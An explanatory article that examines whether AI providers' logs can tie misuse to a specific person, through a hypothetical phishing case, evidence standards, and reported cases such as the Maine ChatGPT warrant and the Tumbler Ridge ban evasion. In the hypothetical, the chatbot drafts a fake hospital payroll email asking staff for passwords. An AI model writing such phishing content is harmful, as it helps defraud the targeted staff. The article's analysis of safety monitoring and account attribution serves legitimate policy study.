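# Can AI Provider Logs Reliably Attribute Misuse to Specific People?

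## What AI providers record and what attribution requires

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models and lets people use them through a website, a phone app or a direct connection between computer programs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. A provider's log contains account details, data about each connection, the prompts people type, the model's responses, and the flags that safety software attaches to conversations that seem to break the rules.

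Some people use AI models for fraud, hacking or planning violence. The provider, the police and sometimes a court then want to know who was responsible, and the provider's log may be their first evidence. Attribution means concluding that a particular person or organisation carried out an act. People disagree about how far a provider log can support such a conclusion. Some hold that the combined records can identify the person, while others hold that they identify an account but not who was using it. Privacy advocates separately argue that providers should keep fewer identifying records, whatever the logs can show.

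### One conversation and the records it leaves

In a hypothetical case, someone opens a chatbot's website on a laptop at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening and signs in to a free account in the name of Dana Reyes. They ask for an email, made to look like it came from a local hospital's payroll office, that tells staff to confirm their passwords. The model writes it, but refuses when they then ask for the code of a fake sign-in page. Dana shares her flat and the laptop with her brother Marco and a lodger.

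If the provider keeps the same records as OpenAI, its log starts at sign-up. According to the 18 May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company collects a name, contact information, account credentials, a date of birth and, from paying customers, payment information and a transaction history. Most of this is whatever the customer chose to type. A payment card is more useful to an investigator than a typed name because it leads to a bank that has its own records of the cardholder, but Dana's account is free and has no card attached.

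When the laptop connects, it automatically sends more data. OpenAI lists the IP address, browser type and settings, time of each request, operating system, device identifiers and device name. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, but many people may share one, and a user can route traffic through somebody else's. In the invented case, the address belongs to the flat's broadband, which all three residents use, and the device name is "Dana's laptop", which Dana chose when she bought it.

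The records also include the conversation itself, with both prompts, the email, the refusal, and any files the user uploaded. People can also reveal who they are in what they type or attach. If the user had chosen to connect a phone's contacts, OpenAI would have a copy of the address book, which would probably be stronger evidence of who owns the phone than anything on the sign-up form.

Last, safety software scans the exchange and flags the payroll email as likely fraud, and a person may then review it. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and the company shut it down. The account's user killed people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described this sequence in a letter to a Canadian minister after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026).

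Lawyers and police sort all these records into two groups. Content is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. Non-content records are the facts around it: names, email addresses, payment details, IP addresses and login times. OpenAI and Anthropic both count government requests this way, and the counts suggest that investigators usually begin with the account holder's details. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content records and 75 for content, while Anthropic received 20 and 2. In the next six months, the OpenAI figures rose to 620 and 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. A safety flag is hard to place in either group because it is a label about a conversation, but software computes it from the user's own words. Neither company's definitions mention safety flags.

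### What the route of access reveals

With a free consumer account, the provider has a direct connection to the user's own device but very little assurance about the user's name. Some providers ask for proof of identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for government-issued ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases". The user presents a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie, and an outside firm called Persona holds the images. Such a check ties a real face to the account on that day, but it doesn't show who is using the account a month later. Someone else could be typing on a laptop that the verified user left open.

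Suppose instead that Dana works for a firm that supplies the hospital, and that the request comes from her work account. The name on the account is much more reliable because her employer vouches for it. OpenAI offers business customers single sign-on, which has staff log in through their employer's own system, and lets the customer decide who has access. The employer has usually met the employee, and may also know who carries which laptop and who was in the building at 9.40. Administrators of a business account can also read its content. But the employer now holds part of the evidence, and on some plans it also decides how long the provider keeps the data.

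Personal and company accounts are not strictly separate. OpenAI may tell an employer that somebody has opened an account with a work email address. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allows Anthropic to link such an account to the employer's account.

The provider's records change most when a request comes through an intermediary, a business that gives its own customers access to a model through its account with the provider. Suppose Dana uses a small company's app for drafting office emails, and the app passes each request to OpenAI through an API, a channel by which one program calls another. The request normally arrives from the company's server, so OpenAI's log contains the company's account and the server's IP address, but not Dana's laptop.

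OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a string that the intermediary attaches to each request to mark which of its customers sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to hash the customer's username or email address before sending it. Hashing turns an input into a scrambled string that is always the same for that input and can't be directly reversed. OpenAI can then see, for example, that one customer sent thirty suspicious requests, and block that customer without learning their name. For visitors who have not logged in, the intermediary can send a session ID, which may last only one visit. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends identifiers but does not require them, and it leaves the intermediary to stop blocked customers from opening new accounts.

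More than one business may sit between the AI provider and the user. Vercel sells a gateway through which app builders reach models from several providers, and it passes an identifier on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the identifier marks the end user "without sending anything that identifies that person". An investigator starting from OpenAI's log would have to ask Vercel or the app company which customer the identifier belongs to. Finding out takes minutes if the app company has kept its customer list and hashing method, but there may be no answer if it never asked its customers for an email address.

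Some API customers leave even less of a record. OpenAI's default log holds prompts, responses and the output of safety classifiers for up to 30 days, but approved customers can exclude their content from it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of business users' data on its strongest models, while OpenAI is testing automated safety checks that do not let the company read the prompts. In these tests, the prompts stay on systems that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls.

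In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, noted that the company did not try to separate customers by nationality, and that much of the difficulty lay in models built into other companies' tools. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* attributed the shutdown to Anthropic having no immediate way to verify who its users were. The episode is weaker evidence about whether providers know users' names than about whether they know their nationalities, since even a true name and a valid payment card would not reveal nationality. Four days before the order, Anthropic had published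 changes to its privacy policy, due to take effect in July, which include terms for identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, those changes cover only consumer accounts, not business plans or the API, where the provider often knows least about the individual.

### From the conversation to a person

Attribution proceeds by steps, and each one needs its own evidence.

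**Conversation to account.** Linking a logged chat to an account is close to automatic, because the provider stores each chat under the account that produced it. It is harder when investigators start with text found outside the log. The hospital's security team has the payroll email but doesn't know which account, or even which company's model, produced it. OpenAI tells police that a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A post by Stanford CIS (2025), the university's Center for Internet and Society, lists as an open question how well OpenAI can search for a prompt and find the account behind it. Finding a person's accounts can also be hard. OpenAI (2026) warns civil litigants that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, postal address or phone number alone, and suggests providing an email address. A person may also have several accounts.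 O'Leary concedes in the letter that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, despite running a system to catch banned users who return.

To link an account to a device or connection, investigators can use the IP address, time and device data in the log. To trace the address to a place, they need the internet company's record of which subscriber was using it at that minute. They also need to rule out a stolen password. Theft by an outsider is unlikely if the payroll conversation came from the same laptop and address as two years of Dana's homework questions and recipes. A first login from an unfamiliar device ten minutes before the request would make theft more likely.

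Providers can usually help least with linking a device to a person, because they cannot see who is using it. Investigators need corroboration, which is evidence from outside the provider's log that supports the same conclusion. They might examine the laptop for separate user profiles, ask the residents where they were, or check whether anybody's phone was in the flat. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a US case in which this step was largely complete before anyone asked a provider for anything. The FBI already knew who the suspect was when it obtained the suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

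**Person to organisation.** Proof that Dana typed the request would not show that anybody told her to. Investigators would also need evidence of employment, payment or instructions. Company announcements can leave this connection unclear. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts "linked to Chinese law enforcement", which could mean an officer acting on orders, a contractor, or an officer with a private project. Investigators can sometimes link a set of accounts to an organisation without being able to name any of its members.

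Doubt accumulates along the way. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that investigators are 99% sure the conversation came from Dana's account. Given that, they are 95% sure it came from the laptop in her flat, and given both, they are 60% sure that Dana was the one using it. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56.

The chance that Dana is responsible may be slightly higher, because she could have used another device. Still, although two of the steps are nearly certain, the overall probability is only a little better than even because one step is weak, and the provider's records help least with that step.

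### How sure is sure enough

Whether 56% is good enough depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

A provider deciding on a ban asks whether the account broke its rules. The payroll email in the log is enough to establish that, whoever typed it, so Dana may lose her account for something Marco did. She can appeal. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly three for every hundred appeals. That ratio does not measure how often innocent people are banned, because many people never appeal and a reviewer can uphold a ban without asking who was typing.

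Telling the police is a separate decision, and OpenAI had set a higher bar for it. In June 2025 its staff banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its referral rule then required. Lawsuits filed in 2026 dispute how the company decided not to tell the police. They allege that its own investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI has since loosened the rule, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the same account. Both versions of the rule depend on how dangerous the conversation looks, not on proof of identity.

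When the police want Dana's chats, US law generally requires a search warrant, which requires probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place, which here is the account. The payroll email in the hospital's inboxes, together with something that ties it to the account, would probably be enough, even if nobody yet knows which resident wrote it. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, which governs when companies such as OpenAI may or must disclose users' records. OpenAI's own policy likewise requires a warrant for content, while a subpoena or court order can be enough for non-content records. An arrest, however, requires probable cause to believe that Dana herself committed the crime. An account in her name on her home broadband might be enough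 for that, but a detective who knew about Marco and the lodger would be wise to search the flat first.

If the hospital sued Dana for its losses, it would have to prove that its case was more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in American courts. On the invented figures, the hospital would narrowly win, but believable testimony that Dana was at the cinema would be enough to defeat its claim.

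A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to put a percentage on this, but 56% is far too low. The defence can also easily argue that if Marco had used the open laptop that evening, the log would show the same account, IP address, device name and prompts. Records that would look the same whoever was typing cannot help a jury choose between the residents. With corroboration, the same log becomes part of a strong case, for example if the lodger was abroad, a hospital badge reader shows Marco on a night shift, and Dana's phone holds a draft of the payroll email from that afternoon.

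Intelligence agencies use another scale. US analysts report how likely a judgement is to be true and, separately, whether their confidence in it is low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Suppose forty hospitals received similar payroll emails. Analysts might conclude with moderate confidence that a known criminal group was behind them, and a government might warn other hospitals on that basis without knowing who was in Dana's flat. AI providers use "confidence" more narrowly in their rules. OpenAI blocks a safety identifier after a "high confidence policy violation", which means confidence that someone broke the rules, not confidence about who that person is.

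## The case that provider logs can identify the person

In Dana's case the last step was the weakest, because the payroll email would look the same whichever resident had typed it. Investigators and prosecutors would reply that most accounts hold more than one conversation. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has probably asked about their work, health, rent and family, writing in full sentences and not expecting anyone else to read the messages. The log links those messages to the identifiers, and detectives can check both against facts outside the log.

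The text can help even when the identifiers are worthless. A careful fraudster can sign up under a false name, use a stolen card and connect through another country, but still mention a knee operation on 4 March, which hospital records could help trace to a patient. The text can also help separate people who share a device. If the person at Dana's laptop had asked, ten minutes before the payroll email, how to word a request to swap a night shift, detectives would look closely at Marco, who works nights at the hospital.

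Details like these narrow the field quickly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200,000 people could have written a conversation, and that it contains three personal details, each true of one person in fifty. If the details are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three is about

200,000 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1.6.

The calculation is wrong when details tend to occur together. Someone who has lived beside an American air base in Germany is much more likely than average to have a parent who served in the military. If half of the people who fit the first two details also fit the third, 40 people remain, which is too many for an arrest but few enough for detectives to investigate each one.

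Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) argues that AI companies should resist broad demands for data, but notes that a chatbot that remembers more is more useful to its user and leaves the company with a fuller record of that user's life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the offences in which investigators have already sought or used chatbot histories. Its arson example is the prosecution over the Palisades fire in California.

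### The Maine warrant

In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which a court in Maine had issued (Brewster, 2025). Since 2019, US Homeland Security Investigations had been looking for a person suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums where users shared images of child sexual abuse. According to heise's *Precedent*, the forums had at least 300,000 users. They ran on Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from by passing it through relays, so investigators could not simply trace an IP address.

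While talking with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some results from two exchanges unrelated to the crimes. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The other concerned a 200,000-word poem, and ChatGPT had replied with a sample in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

Agents applied for the warrant in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wrote in a sworn affidavit that they could not identify the suspect beyond an online username. They therefore described the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which they dated to about 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's replies. The warrant covered April 2025 and required OpenAI to disclose anything that would identify the user, such as a name, login details, IP addresses and records of past sessions. heise, summarising Forbes, reports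 that the order also covered payment data and the user's other conversations.

This was a reverse prompt warrant, in which investigators start from a known prompt and response and ask the provider which account they belong to. Whether US law allows such warrants is a separate question, but this one was unusually unlikely to identify the wrong account. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, compared it with a demand for everyone who had searched for a particular street address, which might catch an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza courier. The Maine request matched only an account that had sent one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. The replies probably narrowed the search more than the prompt did. Plenty of Star Trek fans could have asked about Sherlock Holmes, but ChatGPT varies its wording, so two accounts would almost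 never contain the same long answer.

OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, but the response suggests that OpenAI could find an account from the text of a chat about five months old, at least when the text was distinctive.

DHS identified the administrator from what he said in the forum chats and did not need the spreadsheet. He had told the agent that he was having medical examinations, that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* quoted the criminal complaint on a further clue, his weight. In July and August 2025 he told the agent that he was too overweight for the military to employ him, and later that he was making progress. Military recruiters told investigators about an applicant who had first interviewed in June or July, had been over the weight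 limit for his height, and was now within it. The agents concluded that the administrator was a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material, and the reports from that October do not cover anything after the charge.

Gizmodo also reported that DHS had not asked OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew the man's name. The Congressional Research Service's account contradicts both claims and is the better source because it draws on the affidavit. The agents may have worked out the name between applying for the warrant and making the arrest.

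The case supports the investigators' view of text more than their view of logs. They could not trace the man's connection, but he wrote at length about himself to an undercover agent, and they checked what he wrote with people who had met him. The same remarks in a ChatGPT history would have been just as revealing, but the agents would have had to find the account before they could read them.

### What the logs contributed in other cases

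A student who damaged 17 cars in a Missouri State University car park in 2025 is a popular example of a criminal caught by ChatGPT, but the police had other evidence first. Photos of the suspect went round the campus and a witness recognised him. According to the radio station 97X, he had admitted to this witness that he smashed a windscreen. Investigators matched his shoes to prints on several of the cars. His phone's location data put it near the car park at 2.49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4.04 (Above the Law, 2025).

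Officers found the ChatGPT conversation on the student's phone after he gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. Tech Times UK's *Don't Admit Anything* (2026) describes a 30-page record in which he confessed, asked about his chances of arrest and, at around 4.30, wrote that he was back at his apartment eating mozzarella sticks. One of ChatGPT's replies addressed him by his first name. The chat was powerful evidence because the name, time and place all match what police knew from other sources. Prosecutors have this kind of match in mind when they call chat records strong evidence. Police didn't need OpenAI's own copy of the chat, but it would have been as useful.

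In the Grok case, agents did go to the provider with a warrant, in January 2026. The FBI had already identified the man, whom it accuses of harassing the husband of a woman he exercised with, partly by making hoax emergency calls that sent police to the couple's home. According to the FBI's affidavit, reported jointly by Court Watch and 404 Media, the warrant produced the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the man's training partner. The FBI also alleges that he used Grok to write a complaint about the husband and filed it with the husband's employer. That complaint is a useful check on who was typing, because investigators can compare the logged text with the document the employer received.

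Identity may not be in dispute in one Sydney case. A man has pleaded not guilty to four charges over a breach of the New South Wales courts' online registry. Lang, in *Smartphone ban for alleged hacker after massive breach*, reported that somebody had used a registered account to open 8,769 documents. Police seized two laptops from a home in April 2025. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reported that prosecutors want to rely on the man's ChatGPT conversations, in which he allegedly got help with code to download documents in bulk and "coaching" on what to tell police. His lawyer told the judge that there may be no argument over who did some of the acts, and that prosecutors must prove he knew he was not authorised to do them. The chats are relevant to what he knew because he had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was a crime. It is unclear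 whether prosecutors got the chats from OpenAI or from the laptops.

Two cases in Florida began with the provider. In Lee County, a Claude user allegedly wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human review team reported them, and deputies arrested a woman at her home. Prosecutors had filed a felony charge by 30 September. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said that users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous". He also told a local broadcaster that the woman had said she uses AI like a "diary". If so, she has come close to admitting that she wrote the messages, which is corroboration that a log could not provide. Anthropic had not commented publicly, so it is unclear whether the deputies got her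 name from the sign-up details, a payment record or an IP address traced through an internet company.

In the other case, OpenAI's automated system detected a man's repeated plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI told the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). Police could check the chats against his repeated calls and texts to her. This case had a clearer ending, because he pleaded guilty to all three charges, including aggravated stalking, according to Asia Economy's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. It is probably the best published example for the investigators' side, because a company's report began the case and the account's user admitted the crime.

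After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, going from a suspect the police already had to an account. FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying it had identified an account "believed to be associated with the suspect" and passed this information to law enforcement.

| Case | Did the provider's log lead police to the person? | Where police got the chats | Latest reported stage | Source |
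|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-web administrator, Maine warrant | No; agents used details he gave an undercover agent | Excerpts from the suspect; OpenAI also sent a spreadsheet | Charge filed | heise, Congressional Research Service |
| Student and 17 cars, Missouri | No; a witness, shoe prints and phone location did | The student's phone | Guilty plea; five years' probation and 200 hours of community service | Tech Times UK, 97X |
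| Harassment and Grok videos, US | No; the FBI already had a suspect | xAI, under a warrant | Allegations in an FBI affidavit | Court Watch |
| Court data breach, Sydney | Unclear; the defence may not contest identity | Unclear; OpenAI or the seized laptops | Not-guilty plea; hearing adjourned in September 2026 | Information Age |
| Threat to sheriff's office, Lee County | Apparently yes | Anthropic's report | Felony charge; arraignment set for 2 November 2026 | Constantin |
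| Threats to ex-girlfriend, Florida | Apparently yes | OpenAI's report to the FBI | Guilty plea; eight years' probation | Asia Economy |
| Florida State University shooting | No; police already had a suspect | OpenAI, which volunteered the account | Murder charges | FOX 13 Seattle, Fortune |

In the two cases where the log apparently came first, the users were talking about their own lives, and the press reports don't suggest that they tried to hide who they were. A log is most likely to identify the right person when they used an ordinary account in an ordinary way. The Maine administrator hid his connection, but his account might still have led to him if he had signed up or paid in his own name.

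### Why a report is not an identification

Providers also pass information to authorities without waiting for a warrant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, states that the company's threat intelligence team shares what it learns with authorities where appropriate. Reports of threats are still rare enough to make the news, but reports of child sexual abuse material are routine. US law requires online companies to report apparent instances of such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit whose CyberTipline passes the reports to police.

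OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content from January to June 2026. According to heise, it had reported about 31,500 pieces in the second half of 2024, roughly a quarter as many. In the first half of 2026, it sent about 160 child-safety reports for every government request for user data it received, counting 28 emergency requests.

Each report links material to an account, but police still have to trace the account to a device and the device to a person. The account's owner may even be a victim whose account a criminal has taken over. Software or a reviewer may also have misjudged the material.

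Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026) shows the usual route from report to arrest. xAI reported an X user to NCMEC, which sent a tip to a South Florida police task force in May 2026. Detectives investigated the X account, and deputies arrested a 25-year-old man in July. In another case, which began with Snapchat rather than an AI company, Florida's state police agency, FDLE, received a tip about an account in September 2025. According to its announcement, "further investigation" identified the account's user. Agents found more illegal files on a device and searched the suspect's home in May 2026. Those files were much better evidence about the person than the original report because they were on a device in the suspect's possession.

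The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. OpenAI's figures average about one piece of content per report, so one person who uploads twenty images might account for twenty reports.

### Why published cases over-represent successes

Most of these cases became public because police made an arrest, prosecutors filed a charge or a court unsealed a document. Investigations that end at a café's wi-fi network or a false name seldom get publicized, so news coverage would look much the same whether logs led police to the right person nine times in ten or one time in ten.

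Telling the difference would require counting all the reports and warrant responses, how many led police to a suspect, and how often the suspect was the right one. OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of reports and requests, but not their outcomes.

Sealed warrants can hide successful identifications as well as failed ones. Pfefferkorn noted that other warrants like the one in Maine might still be under seal, and the warrant to xAI is sealed. But a successful investigation normally ends in a public charge, whereas a failed one may never become public. Some wrong identifications do come out, for instance when a defendant is acquitted, but police can also drop a mistaken suspect before anyone outside the investigation hears of it.

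The people in the published cases also made themselves easy to identify. The Maine administrator discussed his weight with a stranger, and the Missouri student unlocked his phone for the police. An offender who signs up with a false name, uses someone else's connection and never types a personal detail is less likely to appear in a table like the one above. The two cases in the table that have reached sentencing both ended in guilty pleas, so no jury had to decide whether the accused had typed the messages.

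## The case that provider logs identify only an account

A defendant can accept that every entry in a provider's log is accurate and still deny the crime by saying that somebody else was using her account. Defence lawyers make this argument, and forensic examiners, who extract and interpret data from computers and phones, generally distinguish between an account and the person using it. A careful examiner reports what an account or device did and leaves it to other evidence to establish who was using it.

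Lawyers have made this argument most fully about Google's records. In March 2026 the Innocence Project (2026), a non-profit that works to free wrongly convicted people, joined a New York University law centre in a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a warrant for Google users' location data. The brief's central point about identity was that this data "tracks logged-in Google accounts, not individuals". Google lets people stay signed in on several devices at once, so a relative, a roommate or a stranger who picked up a signed-in phone may be the one carrying it near a crime scene. A chatbot account can likewise be open on a phone, an office computer and an old tablet that the children use.

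Chat logs have one advantage over location data for investigators. A phone records its position whoever is carrying it, but somebody has to write a prompt, and the text may reveal who they are. Defence lawyers would answer that the text mostly identifies the account's usual user. Two years of messages about Dana's job and family are good evidence that Dana normally uses the account, but weaker evidence that Dana wrote the payroll email, which was not a normal use of it. Someone planning a fraud also has a reason to use another person's account.

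### Shared homes and workplaces

The best-known US ruling on how little a shared internet connection can prove came from a piracy case in Oregon. A film company traced several downloads of its film *The Cobbler* to one IP address in Portland, and Comcast, the internet provider, identified the subscriber as Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could all use the connection. After a phone call with him, the film company's own lawyer concluded that he did not appear to be "the likely infringer". Gonzales testified under oath that he had tried to find out who was responsible and had told everyone to stop, but the questioning produced no better suspect. The company sued him anyway, alleging that he had received more than 400 notices about piracy.

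In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim (McKeown, 2018). The court held that identifying the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle", because several people and devices can share an IP address. The company had to allege "something more" to support a reasonable inference that the subscriber was also the pirate. The court also refused to make subscribers responsible for policing their connections, because doing so could expose anyone who shares with a roommate or fails to keep a neighbour off the wi-fi to liability.

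The ruling matters because the company lost at a stage where a US plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything, only state facts that would make the claim plausible if true. A subscription and 400 unanswered notices were not enough. Prosecutors could fairly reply that an AI account is open to fewer people than a broadband subscription. Anyone within range may be able to use a household's wi-fi, but to use Dana's account a person needs her password or a device on which she is signed in. The ruling also concerns whom a company can sue, and the police may need less than that to search a home. Even so, the account, the address and the device name lead investigators only to a laptop in a flat with three residents, which is the same problem as in the care home, with fewer people.

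Narrowing the suspects to three still helps a lot. To choose among them, an examiner can look at what else happened on the laptop at about 9.40. If someone opened Dana's online bank with her fingerprint at 9.38 and answered her work email at 9.43, Marco would have had to borrow the laptop and return it within five minutes. If the laptop had been idle since Dana's last email at six, the examiner would have much less evidence.

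Workplace logins are harder to attribute to one person because more people know the password, possibly including former employees. A five-person office that buys one subscription produces a log with one name, one payment card and perhaps one IP address for all five. The employer's records may distinguish them if each person signs in to their own computer or uses a badge to enter the building. If they share a reception computer, the staff rota may be the only record of who was using it.

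### Stolen and resold logins

Security firms have counted stolen AI logins, which turn up in criminals' files, but not shared ones, such as a family's, because sharing a password leaves no such record.

Stolen logins often come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other sign-in data from infected computers. According to KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime, criminals pay for access to these programs, often use teams to spread them, and sell the logins through online marketplaces. When a seller called emirking advertised OpenAI logins, KELA checked the samples and found all of them in older infostealer records, CyberInsider reported. The logins had been stolen from users' own computers, where OpenAI could not see the theft, rather than through a breach of OpenAI.

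IBM counted 300,000 ChatGPT logins stolen by infostealers in 2025, according to IT Brew's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (2026). That is about one for every 2,700 of ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) reported more than 3.1 million stolen records tied to OpenAI in 2025, or about one for every 260 users. Part of the tenfold difference may come from what each firm counted, since one person's login can appear in several records. SOCRadar also sells protection against this kind of theft. Neither figure shows how many of the logins thieves used.

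On these figures, theft looks unlikely for any one account, but it could be more likely for the accounts police investigate, which are not a random sample. Suppose, as an invented figure for illustration, that a stolen account is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a fraud request. IBM's count implies about 2,700 other accounts for every stolen one, so among accounts with fraud requests, the ratio of stolen to other accounts is about 100 to 2,700, and roughly 4% are stolen. On SOCRadar's count, the ratio is 100 to 260, and about 28% are stolen. A prosecutor would choose the lower percentage and a defence lawyer the higher one, but neither would know the true multiplier.

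Thieves can sometimes get into an account without its password by stealing a session token, which a browser keeps after a sign-in so that the user does not have to enter the password again on every visit. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a batch of stolen data that criminals gave away on the messaging app Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. The batch contained 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, with passwords, session tokens and other sign-in data. One folder, from a computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded a tampered copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV, included ChatGPT session data.

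If a thief uses a copied token, the log may contain no new sign-in. The theft may instead appear as a sudden change in the session's IP address, browser or operating system, or as activity from the same session in two countries at once. These entries help the account's owner, and they may also help police find the thief, because the unfamiliar address could lead to the thief's own connection. Records from the marketplace that sold the login could show who bought it. But the seller may have sold it more than once, in which case the log would mix several strangers' conversations under the owner's name.

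An account owner who says a thief wrote the conversation can look for malware on the computer, or for a dated copy of the login in a batch of stolen credentials. Either would show only that someone else could have used the account, and a guilty owner with an infected computer could produce the same evidence.

### False details and replacement accounts

Other users open their own accounts with false details. The name may then belong to nobody, or to a real person who has never used the service. If Marco had signed up as Dana Reyes, the sign-up record would look ordinary. The email address would be better evidence, because the email company has its own record of when the address was created and which phone number can recover it.

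Even accurate names, addresses and phone numbers may not lead to an account, as OpenAI's warning to civil litigants suggests. The warning may partly reflect legal caution, since OpenAI also says it may reject overly broad requests. But there is also a practical reason, because many people share a name or an address, and many never give the company a phone number.

Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI shut down her first in June 2025. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI found the second account through a name that came from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the company then gave the account to the police.

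OpenAI presents this as a user getting past a system that looks for people it has banned. The victims' families argue in their lawsuits that there was nothing to get past. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* reports that the suits quote customer-service advice that people with deactivated accounts could register again at once with another email address. Harrison Dupré also takes O'Leary's letter as an apparent admission that the second account was in the attacker's real name. O'Leary did not write that, and an email address or a police tip could also have led OpenAI to the account. But a real name would most simply explain why OpenAI found the account when the name became public. In that case, the company's checks missed a returning user who had given a real name.

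This is strong evidence that a ban applies to an account and may not stop the person. It is weaker evidence that the records could not identify the person, because OpenAI found the second account within about two weeks of the shooting. Checking one known name is much easier than noticing one returning user among hundreds of millions. The RCMP also had evidence that OpenAI did not. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman on a review of electronic devices, social media and online activity. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the conversations released with some redactions, so outsiders may soon see more of them.

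Chat content can link accounts when sign-up details do not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts and kept working on the same code across conversations. That is good reason to think one operator ran all the accounts, but it does not reveal the operator's name, and a small team sharing files could leave a similar pattern. OpenAI added that it could not independently verify anything the operator did outside its service.

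Providers can sometimes check a user's account of their activity against outside evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators searched public sources for tactics one user had described to ChatGPT and found online activity consistent with some of them. This makes it more likely that the user was describing something real. To learn who the user was, investigators would still need records of the person, such as a payment or an employment file.

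### Connections routed through other people's networks

The IP address in a log is the last point from which a request reached the provider. When someone uses a virtual private network (VPN), the log contains the address of the VPN company's server instead of their own. These addresses are often easy to recognise because they belong to hosting companies or appear on public lists. An investigator who recognises one knows that it does not reveal where the user was.

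Traffic routed through a stranger's home is more dangerous, because the IP address looks like an ordinary household's. The household may have an unsecured router, or malware may be relaying other people's traffic through one of its computers. Police who rely on the internet company's subscriber record alone could search the wrong home.

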